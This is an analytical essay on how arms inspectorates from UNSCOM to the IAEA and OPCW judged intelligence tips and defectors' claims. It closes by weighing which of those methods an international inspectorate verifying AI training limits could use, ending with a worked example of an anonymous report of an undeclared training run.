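The discovery after the war also showed American intelligence agencies that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than they had thought. In November 1990 they had thought it unlikely to have one until the late 1990s, according to *Case Study*. The agencies reasonably concluded that Iraq could hide a large programme, but they relied too heavily on this conclusion a decade later.

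UNSCOM kept its targets secret, even from most of its own inspectors. Ritter gave his drivers sealed envelopes to open once the convoy was moving. He believed that Iraqi security forces could clear a site in 15 minutes, so a leak could ruin an inspection. A leak could also make the inspection a poor test of the tip, because an empty building would be weak evidence that the source was wrong if Iraq knew where the team was going.

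### Growth media and import records

Iraq insisted until 1995 that it had never had an offensive biological weapons programme. Inspectors suspected a plant at al-Hakam, which Iraq said made chicken feed. The plant was remote, with a double fence and watchtowers, and had animal cages large enough for monkeys. When Ekeus asked for drawings of one building, Iraq supplied drawings of the walls, ceiling and floor but claimed to have lost the part showing the ventilation, the most revealing part of a germ laboratory. UNSCOM also found that Iraq had imported expensive air filters, which Iraqi officials said farmers needed because of the smell of cows.

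The decisive evidence was growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. UNSCOM learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes in the late 1980s. Iraq said the media were for hospitals, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the supply would have lasted nearly two centuries, though it would have spoiled within a few years. The media had also come in large drums, while hospital laboratories buy small packages. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. On 1 July 1995 it admitted producing germs for weapons, but it still denied putting them into any.

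The suppliers' records were good evidence because they came from outside Iraq, where Iraqi officials could not hide or destroy them, and from companies with nothing to gain by inventing them. Such sales often embarrassed the companies and their governments, however, so UNSCOM kept suppliers' names confidential even when members of the US Congress wanted to publish them. Ekeus compared this to a journalist protecting a source. In 1996 the Security Council required all member states to report sales to Iraq of listed goods with both civilian and military uses, as the Arms Control Association's *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq* describes.

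### Hussein Kamel

On 8 August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq did not know what he would reveal, so it hurried to make its own disclosures first. It admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and blamed Kamel for hiding the truth. Iraqi officials then led Ekeus to a chicken farm, where, by Ritter's count, UNSCOM collected 1.5 million pages of documents. Ritter thought the documents were more valuable than Kamel's technical information, which was limited.

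Ekeus and two colleagues questioned Kamel in Amman on 22 August. Kamel described the old programmes, but said that he had ordered the destruction of all the chemical weapons and that no biological or nuclear weapons or missiles remained. He thought that Iraq had kept blueprints and some production equipment. In February 1996 he returned to Iraq, where the regime had him killed.

The record of the interview with Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, stayed confidential until *Newsweek* described it in early 2003. In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney cited Kamel as one of the sources for his claim that Iraq had resumed its nuclear weapons effort. In February 2003 Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had admitted making the nerve agent VX only after Kamel defected. Neither mentioned that Kamel had said the weapons no longer existed.

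There were reasons to doubt Hussein Kamel's claim that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. He might have been protecting himself, and Scott Ritter says that he became delusional in Jordan. But he had run the weapons programmes and wanted Western support against Saddam, so he had more to gain by exaggerating the threat than by denying it. American investigators found after the invasion that he had been broadly right. Analysts could reasonably have believed his account of the past programmes while doubting that the weapons had been destroyed, but their readers needed to know that he had claimed both.

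### What governments took in return

UNSCOM's inspectors signed a promise to report only to its chairman. Governments lent and paid many of them, including Ritter, whose salary the US Defense Department paid from 1995. He said inspectors from every country briefed their own governments anyway, and accused Russia and France of passing information to Iraq. Ekeus tried to control the practice by approving contacts in advance when a government was open about them.

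American rules also delayed useful information. According to Ritter, the United States could pass on Israeli intelligence only if its own sources confirmed it, so reports that Israel meant for UNSCOM piled up in Washington. UNSCOM eventually approached Israel directly, and from 1995 Israeli analysts worked with Ritter on U-2 film and helped him identify the Iraqi security units that moved and hid banned material.

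UNSCOM then began eavesdropping on those units. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that inspectors carried commercial radio scanners into Iraq in 1996 and 1997, and that the recordings went to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis. The same units guarded Saddam, so recordings that could help inspectors find documents could also help a government that wanted to overthrow him. Ritter said his team discarded anything about Saddam's personal safety, but the team could not make the foreign services that analysed the recordings do the same.

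UNSCOM did not always benefit from the intelligence it helped collect. In September 1996 Ekeus complained to the CIA's director that the commission had carried out three special collection missions that year and had not seen the data, according to a January report in The Washington Post (Gellman 1999). Ritter claimed that the United States took over the eavesdropping in 1998 and had not briefed UNSCOM on the results by the time he resigned in August. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch 1999) also quotes Richard Butler's denial that he had handed the operation over. The Irish Times article *UN must \`act firmly' on US spy charges* cites another newspaper's report that the Americans did pass some of the material to UNSCOM.

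In March, a second Washington Post article (Gellman 1999) made the more serious claim that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's equipment to intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications, which had little to do with banned weapons. The antennas were reportedly inside relay stations the technicians had built for a system that, from 1996, sent pictures by radio from cameras at Iraqi sites to UNSCOM's Baghdad office. The US government reportedly told neither Ekeus nor Butler, but the CIA notified Charles Duelfer, the American deputy to both men. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi agents regularly took the stations apart and should have found the antennas. The US government would neither confirm nor deny it.

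The disclosures were only one cause of UNSCOM's end. Iraq had been obstructing inspections for months, and the inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. But Iraq had for years accused UNSCOM of spying, and the disclosures showed that the accusation was at least partly true. Russia was calling for UNSCOM to be abolished. A UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, although 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, according to Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, which Blix agreed to lead.

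### Tips for Blix's inspectors

UNMOVIC and the IAEA began inspections in November 2002. Blix wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to inspectors, and he let very few people handle it. During the inspections, the Congressional Research Service (2003) warned that the new rules on sharing intelligence and recruiting inspectors might hinder them.

Blix asked governments for tips because Iraq's 12,000-page declaration left many questions unanswered. In early January 2003, when inspectors had already visited about 125 sites, Powell said that the United States had begun to provide "significant intelligence", as Dawn reported. Blix's deputy, Demetrius Perricos, later told reporters that some tips had been useful but others were "speculations", according to USA Today.

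The counts come from different speakers at different times, but they are consistent enough to show the pattern.

| What someone counted | Number | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections by 14 February 2003 | More than 400, at over 300 sites | Blix's report to the Security Council |
| Inspections in all | About 700 | Blix, in a later talk |
| Sites that American and British intelligence suggested and inspectors checked | About three dozen | Blix, in later statements |
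| Sites in British tips | 19, of which inspectors visited seven and partly examined two more | Iraq Inquiry |
| Tips that led to any find | 3 | Blix, in several statements |

The February figures come from ReliefWeb's *No illicit weapons found so far but more 'credible' proof from Iraq*, and the figure of three dozen sites comes from Associated Press (2010). According to the Iraq Inquiry, the British tips drew on about 30 pieces of intelligence from human sources and satellites. An IAEA article lists the three finds as a stash of nuclear documents, some missile boosters and several empty warheads for chemical weapons.

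In his February report, Blix described the documents, which inspectors had found in a private home, as a success for intelligence. He also thought visits to empty sites had been useful because they showed that the suspected items were not there. After Washington handed over documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger, the IAEA exposed them as forgeries.

### What the empty visits meant

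Blix said of the three finds, "That shook me a bit," because governments had promised him their best intelligence (quoted by Penketh (2003) in *Blix*). The finds should have shaken the intelligence services too, as some invented figures show. If only one tip in five was right, and inspectors found hidden weapons half the time when the tip was right, each visit would have a 10% chance of finding weapons. The chance of finding none in 36 independent visits would be about 2%.

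The 36 failures might not have been independent, because Iraq could have been clearing every site before the inspectors arrived. If Iraq did this so well that inspectors would find weapons at only one genuine site in 20, there would be a 16% chance of 36 failures even if every tip was right. So the results meant either that most of the tips were wrong or that Iraq was extraordinarily good at hiding weapons. To tell which, analysts had to look for separate evidence of the hiding.

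Blix told the Security Council in February 2003 that inspectors arrived without notice, and that he had seen no convincing sign that Iraq knew in advance where they were going. Powell had shown the Council satellite photographs that he took as evidence of Iraq cleaning up a site. Blix replied, as the Iraq Inquiry notes, that the vehicles in them might have been moving munitions routinely. Three days after Powell's speech, inspectors visited the site where Curveball claimed to have worked and found no sign of biological weapons.

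American analysts had in effect started to require proof that Iraq had no weapons, according to *Case Study*. Some treated contrary evidence as a sign that Iraq was still hiding its programmes. For example, the aluminium tubes had the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts who thought the tubes were for enriching uranium called the rockets a cover story.

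The services could have used the inspectors' visits to check individual sources. Suppose a service thought a defector was 50% likely to be genuine, and that a genuine defector would be right about 70% of the sites he named. Suppose also that inspectors had a 50% chance of finding weapons at a site he was right about. If they found nothing at the first three sites, the chance that he was genuine would fall to about 22%. The service should then doubt the other sites he had named and anything else it had believed on his word. Lord Butler's 2004 review expressed surprise that neither British officials nor the intelligence services had re-evaluated their intelligence as the negative results accumulated.

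The visits could not prove that Iraq had no banned weapons. In January 2003 Blix warned that there was "no guarantee" against weapons at other sites, underground or in mobile units, according to PBS's *Inspectors Say They've Found No "Smoking Gun" in Iraq* (2003). He suspected for a long time that Iraq still had anthrax. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* also mentions allegations that governments had not shared all their usable intelligence with the inspectors. If governments kept back their best tips, the poor results would be weaker evidence against their sources. But a government that did so would have given up the most direct test available of whether those sources were right.

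### Where the inspectors disagreed

Ritter believed that Iraq's concealment forced UNSCOM to work closely with intelligence services. The work taught him a great deal about how Iraq hid things. In October 1998 he was sure that Iraq still had banned weapons, but investigators found none after the 2003 invasion. Iraq had other reasons to hide documents and protect Saddam's guards, so its concealment did not necessarily mean it had weapons. An inspector who works that closely with an intelligence service may adopt its assumptions as well as its methods.

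Ekeus allowed some information to go back to a government when he thought it had a legitimate interest. Blix's one-way rule was stricter and did more to protect the inspectors' reputation, but it gave the services less help in checking their sources. The tradeoff seems worthwhile, since the services could still learn the main result of a visit, whether the inspectors found anything, from reports to the Security Council.

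Ritter and Blix also differed on how much inspectors need to know about where a tip came from. Ritter wanted to question the defector behind a tip in person, because otherwise inspectors might not realise that two governments were passing on the same man's story. Blix accepted that intelligence services had to protect their sources, and told the Security Council that inspectors should report only evidence they could examine themselves and present publicly. The source then matters less, because a tip only tells inspectors where to look. Blix's approach also avoids a problem UNSCOM had in its last years. Ritter admitted that the commission could not tell the Council exactly what it was looking for, because it did not trust some members. Iraq could then dismiss an inspection as a provocation.

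Everyone agreed that the inspectors must choose the sites. According to Ritter, the Americans almost ran some missions themselves in 1991, until UNSCOM insisted on planning its own. He also claimed that in 1998 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, persuaded Richard Butler to cancel inspections, but Butler maintained that the decisions were his own. A government that supplies most of the tips can influence the choice of sites without giving orders. UNMOVIC was less exposed to this influence because only about three dozen of the more than 300 sites it visited came from intelligence tips.

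## How international bodies without spies weigh outside information today

Hans Blix wanted his inspectors in Iraq to report only evidence they could examine themselves. Not all bodies that do similar work today follow that rule. None of the four in this table runs secret agents, and all take information from outsiders who may have their own motives for giving it.

| Body | Who can supply information | Must they reveal its origin? | What it can lead to | How the accused can answer |
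|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | States, organisations and individuals | No, but the agency can press for details | Questions, inspections, a report to its board and then to the Security Council | Explain, and give inspectors access |
| Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in Syria | States, other organisations and witnesses | Not in public | A finding that someone used chemical weapons, and since 2018 a finding about who did | Written comments and questions |
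| UN sanctions panels | States, companies and witnesses | To the panel, which can withhold names from readers | A recommendation to blacklist a person or firm | A reply before publication, where possible |
| UN peacekeeping missions | Local people, and states that volunteer it | No | Warnings, patrols and protection of civilians | No procedure, since the mission isn't judging anyone |

### Nuclear inspectors and other people's intelligence

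The IAEA's founding statute asks member states to share information they think would help the agency. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the great majority of its information comes from its own inspections and from the inspected states, which send it around 700,000 accounting entries a year. Third-party information, which is anything someone volunteers about another state, is "a very small part" of the total. It includes reports of attempted purchases and information that states collect "through national means", which often means intelligence.

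The paper describes a checking process instead of a grading code. Specialists judge whether a claim is technically sound and whether its source is credible. A team assigned to the country compares the claim with everything else the agency knows, and several layers of staff review the team's report. If a doubt remains, the agency always starts by raising it with the state concerned. The agency says that some third-party information has proved accurate and some has lacked credibility, but gives no numbers. A count like the one Blix gave for tips about Iraq would be much more informative.

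When its questions don't resolve a matter, the agency can demand a special inspection of an undeclared place. It did so in February 1993, after the United States let the board see satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Board members could judge the photographs for themselves, which they could not have done with an agent's report.

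### The documents about Iran

In 2005 the International Atomic Energy Agency learned that a member state had documents suggesting that Iran had worked on a nuclear warhead. The material ran to more than a thousand pages and included letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings. In a 117-page assessment in 2008, Iran confirmed some names of people, places and organisations but called the documents forged.

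An annex to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2011) explains why the agency found the information "overall, credible". The documents were technically complex, were consistent with one another, and contained the kind of routine correspondence a real programme produces. The agency questioned the member state that had supplied them about its forensic tests and underlying sources. More than ten other states supplied information that tended to agree with the documents, such as financial records and the travel of people allegedly involved. The agency added its own satellite images, inspection results and interviews.

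Some of these reasons are better than others. A genuine programme would leave behind consistent documents with real names in them, but a competent forger would produce them too. The other states may also have been repeating one another. The annex calls the sources independent but does not explain how the agency established this. Allied services share a great deal of information, as the Curveball case showed.

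The agency's own interviews are harder to dismiss. A member state said that a foreign expert who had spent much of his career in his own country's weapons programme had helped Iran with explosives. The agency confirmed through three separate routes, including an interview with the man himself, that he was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. Officially he was there to help make tiny diamonds with explosives, so his presence doesn't prove that he worked on a bomb, but it does show that part of the state's information was correct.

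The annex also usually indicates whether a claim came from one state, two or several. For example, it attributes the account of a large explosives test in 2003 to a single state. This detail is more useful than the overall verdict, which grades everything the same. Iran had less to examine, because the agency had been shown some of the documents but not given copies it could pass on, and it is hard to prove that a document is forged without a copy.

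### Russia's objections, and the findings of 2025

Russia led the opposition to this use of intelligence. Its diplomats objected that under the agency's new "state-level concept", in which the agency assesses a country's nuclear activities as a whole, hostile governments could influence which states faced the closest scrutiny. They wanted the agency to base its conclusions on states' declarations and inspectors' own findings. The 2014 paper, partly a reply to such worries, promised that the concept would create no new rights or obligations and that the board would continue to hear how the agency used third-party information.

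Russia's worry was reasonable after Iraq. But an agency that relied only on declarations would have learned much less about Iran. According to the 2011 annex, Iran built several enrichment plants in secret and declared them only after the agency had heard about them from others.

The agency had stronger evidence when a tip led to something it could measure. In 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took samples there the next year and found uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain. In May 2025 the agency concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material at undeclared places, some of which had been part of a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran suggested sabotage and said the case rested on Israeli forgeries. Someone could in principle scatter uranium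 particles, but doing so at several sites inside Iran would be much harder than forging a document.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Iran accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack and suspended cooperation. The samples were good evidence no matter who had supplied the tip, but the agency still seemed to serve the country that supplied it.

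### Sanctions panels and the 2006 standards

When the UN Security Council imposes sanctions, it often appoints a small panel of experts to find out who is breaking them. A Council working group failed for more than five years to agree on how sanctions should operate, largely because of the positions of some permanent members, according to Security Council Report's *Sanctions Implementation* (2007). In 2006 the group adopted a report that included standards for the panels' methods.

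The standards call for verified documents and, where possible, the experts' own observations. Otherwise, panels should corroborate a claim through several independent sources, giving more weight to first-hand witnesses and the main people involved. They should also let those they accuse respond, where appropriate and possible. Strict corroboration suits a panel better than a spy service, because the panel publicly accuses named people and has no secret reporting that such a rule would exclude.

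The standards have an uncertain legal status. In *Resolution 1732* (2006), the UN Security Council only "takes note with interest" of them, which Security Council Report interpreted as tacit approval. Governments have since complained about panels' evidence and objectivity, and about how little some panels consult the states concerned before publishing. A permanent member of the Council can also veto a panel's renewal to protect itself or an ally. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel on North Korea, which had been examining reports of North Korean arms shipments to Russia.

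### Degrees of certainty in Syria

Investigators of chemical attacks in Syria have stated their confidence in several ways. A joint UN and OPCW team that worked from 2015 to 2017 sorted its evidence into "overwhelming", "substantial", "sufficient" and "insufficient". The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which determines whether an attack took place, has used phrases such as "likely" and "high degree of confidence".

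Its more recent reports rely on "reasonable grounds", which OPCW (2023) calls the standard that international fact-finding bodies consistently adopt. It is lower than the standard for criminal conviction, and nobody has attached a percentage to it. Using one standard makes reports easier to compare, but readers can no longer tell whether a finding barely met it or was nearly certain.

The mission collects samples, interviews witnesses and keeps a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held a sample between the site and the laboratory. If it cannot reach the site, it has to accept samples from others and admit that the chain is incomplete, as it did after the 2017 attack on Khan Shaykhun. However, samples from the Syrian government, which denied responsibility, also contained the nerve agent sarin, a result the accused government had no reason to fake.

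Interviews can be less reliable if the accused state controls the area. In April 2018 Russia brought witnesses to The Hague to deny that there had been a chemical attack in Douma, a town near Damascus. After the Syrian government fell, medical workers from Douma told journalists that officials had pressed them to deny the attack.

### The dispute over Douma

In March 2019 the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon in Douma. According to Bellingcat's *The OPCW FFM's Report on the April 7th 2018 Douma Chemical Attack* (2019), the mission relied on witnesses, samples, toxicology and ballistics. Two months later a website published an internal assessment by an OPCW inspector. He thought the two gas cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from aircraft, which would suggest that opponents of the Syrian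 government had staged the attack.

OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) was the organisation's response to the leak. Investigators from outside the OPCW interviewed 29 people. They found that "Inspector A", who wrote the leaked document, had played a minor supporting role and had not seen the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the work of three independent experts on the cylinders. Most of the analysis took place in the seven months after he stopped helping. He had continued his study against instructions and had misled university professors into thinking the organisation was officially employing them. "Inspector B", who also challenged the findings, had agreed in writing to the interim report and left before the mission did most of its analysis. Both refused to cooperate, and the investigators could not establish who had leaked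 the document.

This criticism is mainly about the inspectors' limited access to the evidence, and it is strong on that point. Two insiders who had seen only part of the evidence were poorly placed to judge the whole. But Inspector A had helped take measurements at one location, and an engineering argument can be right even if its author broke the rules. The investigators were asked to examine confidentiality, so their findings don't show whether his calculations were wrong.

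Outside critics raised other points. *Analytical Points* (2019), from the Courage Foundation, which campaigns for whistleblowers, made the fair objection that the final report relied on the levels of certain chlorine compounds without stating them, so readers could not tell whether they were above normal background. *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* complained that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a final report within 30 days of a team's return. But that rule covers formal investigations under the treaty, and the mission seems to have worked under a separate arrangement with Syria.

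Syria, the accused government, and its ally Russia used the official route, sending written comments in March and April 2019, and OPCW (2019) published its replies. UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack* describes the two-year inquiry that a second OPCW team then carried out. In January 2023 the team blamed the Syrian air force for the attack, which killed 43 people the team could name. It had also investigated the claim that someone staged the attack and found no solid evidence for it. The second team still belonged to the organisation that the critics distrusted, but it had gathered more evidence, and its conclusion deserves more weight than the leaked assessment.

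### How a state can demand an inspection

Two treaties let one state demand an inspection of another, and each tries to discourage false accusations. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accuser must identify the site, the rule it thinks the other state has broken, and the information its concern is based on. The OPCW's Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it requires the votes of three-quarters of the council's 41 members, and neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in the decision. If the request was abusive, the council can consider making the accuser pay some of the costs.

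The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, would instead require at least 30 of the 51 members of its council to approve an inspection, within 96 hours of the request. The accused state would first have a chance to explain the suspicious event. A state that made a frivolous or abusive request could have to pay for the preparations and could temporarily lose its right to request inspections or its seat on the council.

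A chemical inspection can go ahead if as few as 11 members decline to object, while 22 members could block a nuclear test-ban inspection by declining to approve it. The test-ban rule gives more protection against a planted report, but it also gives more protection to a violator with allies among the members.

The test-ban treaty also limits the evidence that can support an inspection request. The request must rest on data from the treaty's own monitoring stations, which detect things like earth tremors and radioactive gas, or on technical information that a state has collected in line with international law. An employee's account could not support a request by itself, however good the employee's access. The chemical treaty has no such limit, but no state has ever requested one of its challenge inspections, so nobody knows how its council would treat a request based on a human source.

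### Peacekeepers who grade sources

The United Nations was long wary of intelligence work. *UN Peacekeeping Intelligence* (2010) recounts that in 1960 Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld refused to support a permanent UN intelligence agency because the organisation must have "clean hands". But peacekeepers in dangerous places still needed to know who might attack them. The UN Department of Peace Operations' policy *Peacekeeping-Intelligence* (2019) now allows them to gather information but bans clandestine methods. It also requires missions to stay independent of national intelligence systems, though they can accept intelligence that states volunteer. The International Peace Institute's *Finding the UN Way* (2020) notes that the policy avoids defining "peacekeeping-intelligence".

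The UN Department of Peace Operations' *Acquisition of Information from Human Sources for Peacekeeping-Intelligence* (2020) sets the rules for dealing with human sources. Staff can approach a source only if other ways of getting the information have failed or were inconclusive. They must work at least in pairs and cannot hide that they work for the UN. They cannot pay sources, give them gifts or encourage them to break the law. They can ask a source to find something out but cannot "task" the source to do it, which presumably means the source must feel free to refuse.

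Each source gets an alias and a letter for reliability, and each item of information gets a number for credibility, much as in the NATO code. The guidelines give the example of a local source graded B who reports something graded 3. Even the instructions for the register swap the two terms, calling for "source credibility" and "information reliability". Since staff can meet the same person repeatedly, the letter can come to reflect that person's track record, which is rarely possible with someone who writes to the IAEA once.

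The ban on payment removes one reason to invent reports, though a villager may still invent one to get the UN to act against a rival. The rules on sovereignty restrict the use of more valuable sources. A mission cannot use an employee of the host state unless both the head of mission and the host state approve in advance. A patrol could listen to a soldier who volunteered a warning that his own army planned to attack a village, but the mission would need his government's permission to start asking him for more.

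## Which methods an international AI inspectorate could use

No international body inspects AI laboratories, and as of December 2026 no treaty limits how powerful AI models can be. Some governments and companies have taken steps that an inspectorate could build on, and researchers have drafted treaties that would create one.

### What exists in December 2026

In September the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in what they call the technology, since Donald Trump prefers "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next meeting was due by November. Before that month's summit in Shenzhen,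 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would also cover how to test advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

Bessent later said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither the talks nor the incident channel appears to give either country a right to check what the other reports. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so an inspectorate seems unlikely while he is president.

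In November 2025, the European Union's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. The channel is the closest existing thing to a tip line for an AI inspectorate, but the office enforces one bloc's law on companies and does not check whether states keep a treaty.

Outside evaluators now work inside some companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and access broadly similar to that of its own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it granted the access because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it is commercially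 sensitive or could help malicious actors. States would make the same argument to inspectors.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

All this is voluntary, and the companies largely set the terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic.

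A dispute at OpenAI shows why insiders might hesitate to talk even to evaluators their employer has invited. In autumn 2026 the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their phones.

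### What researchers have proposed

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. A technical body would monitor data centres with inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic, and operators would declare what their chips were doing.

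The draft treaty also relies on people. The United States and China would interview researchers, place auditors in risky organisations and pass on their own intelligence. Member states would also have to protect whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Three use chip features or devices attached to chips, and still need a lot of research. States could start the other three sooner: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of whistleblower programmes and interviews within a year as "high". But Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of both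 unclear, because a state could involve only a few loyal people in a violation.

These designs need insiders partly because AI research leaves few physical traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that only chips and data centres leave a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. Its suggestions include anonymous reporting channels, interviews with researchers and people close to them, and searches approved by an international judge whom the host country has accepted.

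Baker and colleagues would leave spying to national agencies, since an inspectorate with its own spies would expose its members to new risks. But the inspectorate could not rely on a steady supply of intelligence. Nuclear treaties do not require states to share any, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes the sharing that does happen as "voluntary, informal, and inconsistent".

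### What the inspectorate would lack

Most of the inspectorate's sources would be strangers who report once, often anonymously, and it would have no handlers to get to know them. It would also have few potential sources. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and a secret project could use far fewer people. The number may also fall as AI systems do more of the work. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies could train automated engineers to report violations. Someone could remove that training, but that person would be another possible witness.

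The inspectorate could neither force anyone to talk nor protect those who did. The draft treaty would require member states to prevent retaliation, so the state that an employee accuses would often be responsible for the employee's safety. Scher and colleagues suggest that other states could offer asylum and money. This would help genuine witnesses, but it would also give people the same motive Curveball had to invent a story.

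Baker and colleagues point out that a smaller country might trust the United States to catch China cheating, and China to catch the United States, because each would want to. That motive gives each country reason to look hard for violations, but also to send the inspectorate exaggerated or planted reports. Scher and colleagues mention the intelligence agencies' rule that nobody may pass on shared information without the originator's permission. If an AI inspectorate adopted that rule, three governments could send it the same rumour and none would be free to say where it came from.

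### Judging the methods

In this table, "usable now" means an inspectorate could adopt the method on its first day, without new technology or special rights under the treaty.

| Method | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Letter and number grades | Usable if adapted | Almost every source would be an F, which readers tend to mistake for a bad mark. Inspectors should record how the source knows. |
| Likelihood reasoning | Usable now | It works on one report from a stranger and makes inspectors estimate how often false reports arrive, though the figures will be guesses. |
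| Questions with known answers | Usable if adapted | Inspectors need facts that outsiders don't know and a channel through which an anonymous source can reply. |
| Long-term validation | Not usable | It needs a source who keeps reporting, and most insiders would report once. |
| Review by separate staff | Usable now | Staff who receive a report can become attached to it even if they never meet the source. Reviewers must be free to write down their doubts. |
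| Polygraph | Not usable | The source has to be present and agree to it. Researchers dispute its accuracy, and a state could prepare a false source to pass. |
| Interviews | Usable if adapted | The cognitive interview suits a willing witness, but officials of the accused state must stay out of the room. |
| Deception checklists | Usable now | They take little time and prompt good questions. Nobody has shown that they detect planted reports, so inspectors shouldn't treat the answers as a score. |
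| Competing hypotheses | Usable if adapted | Listing the explanations is worthwhile, but inspectors should give each a probability. The scoring matrix did not help in trials and tends to favour deception. |
| Source descriptors | Usable if adapted | Readers need to know about access and motive, but a description of someone in a team of ten can reveal who it is. |
| Legal-style thresholds | Usable if adapted | The treaty would have to specify how much evidence each step needs and who decides. |

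Long-term validation would still work for governments, because they would report repeatedly. The inspectorate could keep a private record of each government's tips, the sites it visited because of them, and what it found. It would have to interpret a low success rate carefully, since the accused state may have cleared the sites. But a government that knew about the record would have some reason to send fewer guesses.

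Interviews would need the most changes. The draft treaty would allow a researcher's home state to oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, and few people will accuse their government in front of one of its officials. Interviews on neutral ground, with guarantees of safety, would be better. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies could regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. To protect trade secrets, the inspectors and the company would agree in advance which subjects the questions could cover.

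Baker and colleagues also note that interviews would be more robust with much better lie-detection technology than exists today. They don't recommend developing it, because it would be easy to abuse.

### An anonymous report of an undeclared training run

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the inspectorate receives an anonymous message through a channel that allows replies. The writer claims to work at a declared data centre and says the laboratory there trained a model in March with 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, using 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 12 days. The writer also says the laboratory recorded this work as answering customers' queries.

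The inspectors can start by checking whether the numbers fit together. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and Baker and colleagues note that laboratories commonly achieve around half that in training. At that rate, 4,000 chips would do 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. The claim is possible, but anyone who understands the subject could have worked out figures that fit.

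The writer gets an F in the NATO code, and the information should get a 3 if nothing conflicts with it except the laboratory's declaration. Giving it a 4 or a 5 because it contradicts the declaration would mark down every true report of a secret violation. A reader learns very little from F3, so the inspectors should add that the writer claims first-hand knowledge and that nobody has confirmed it.

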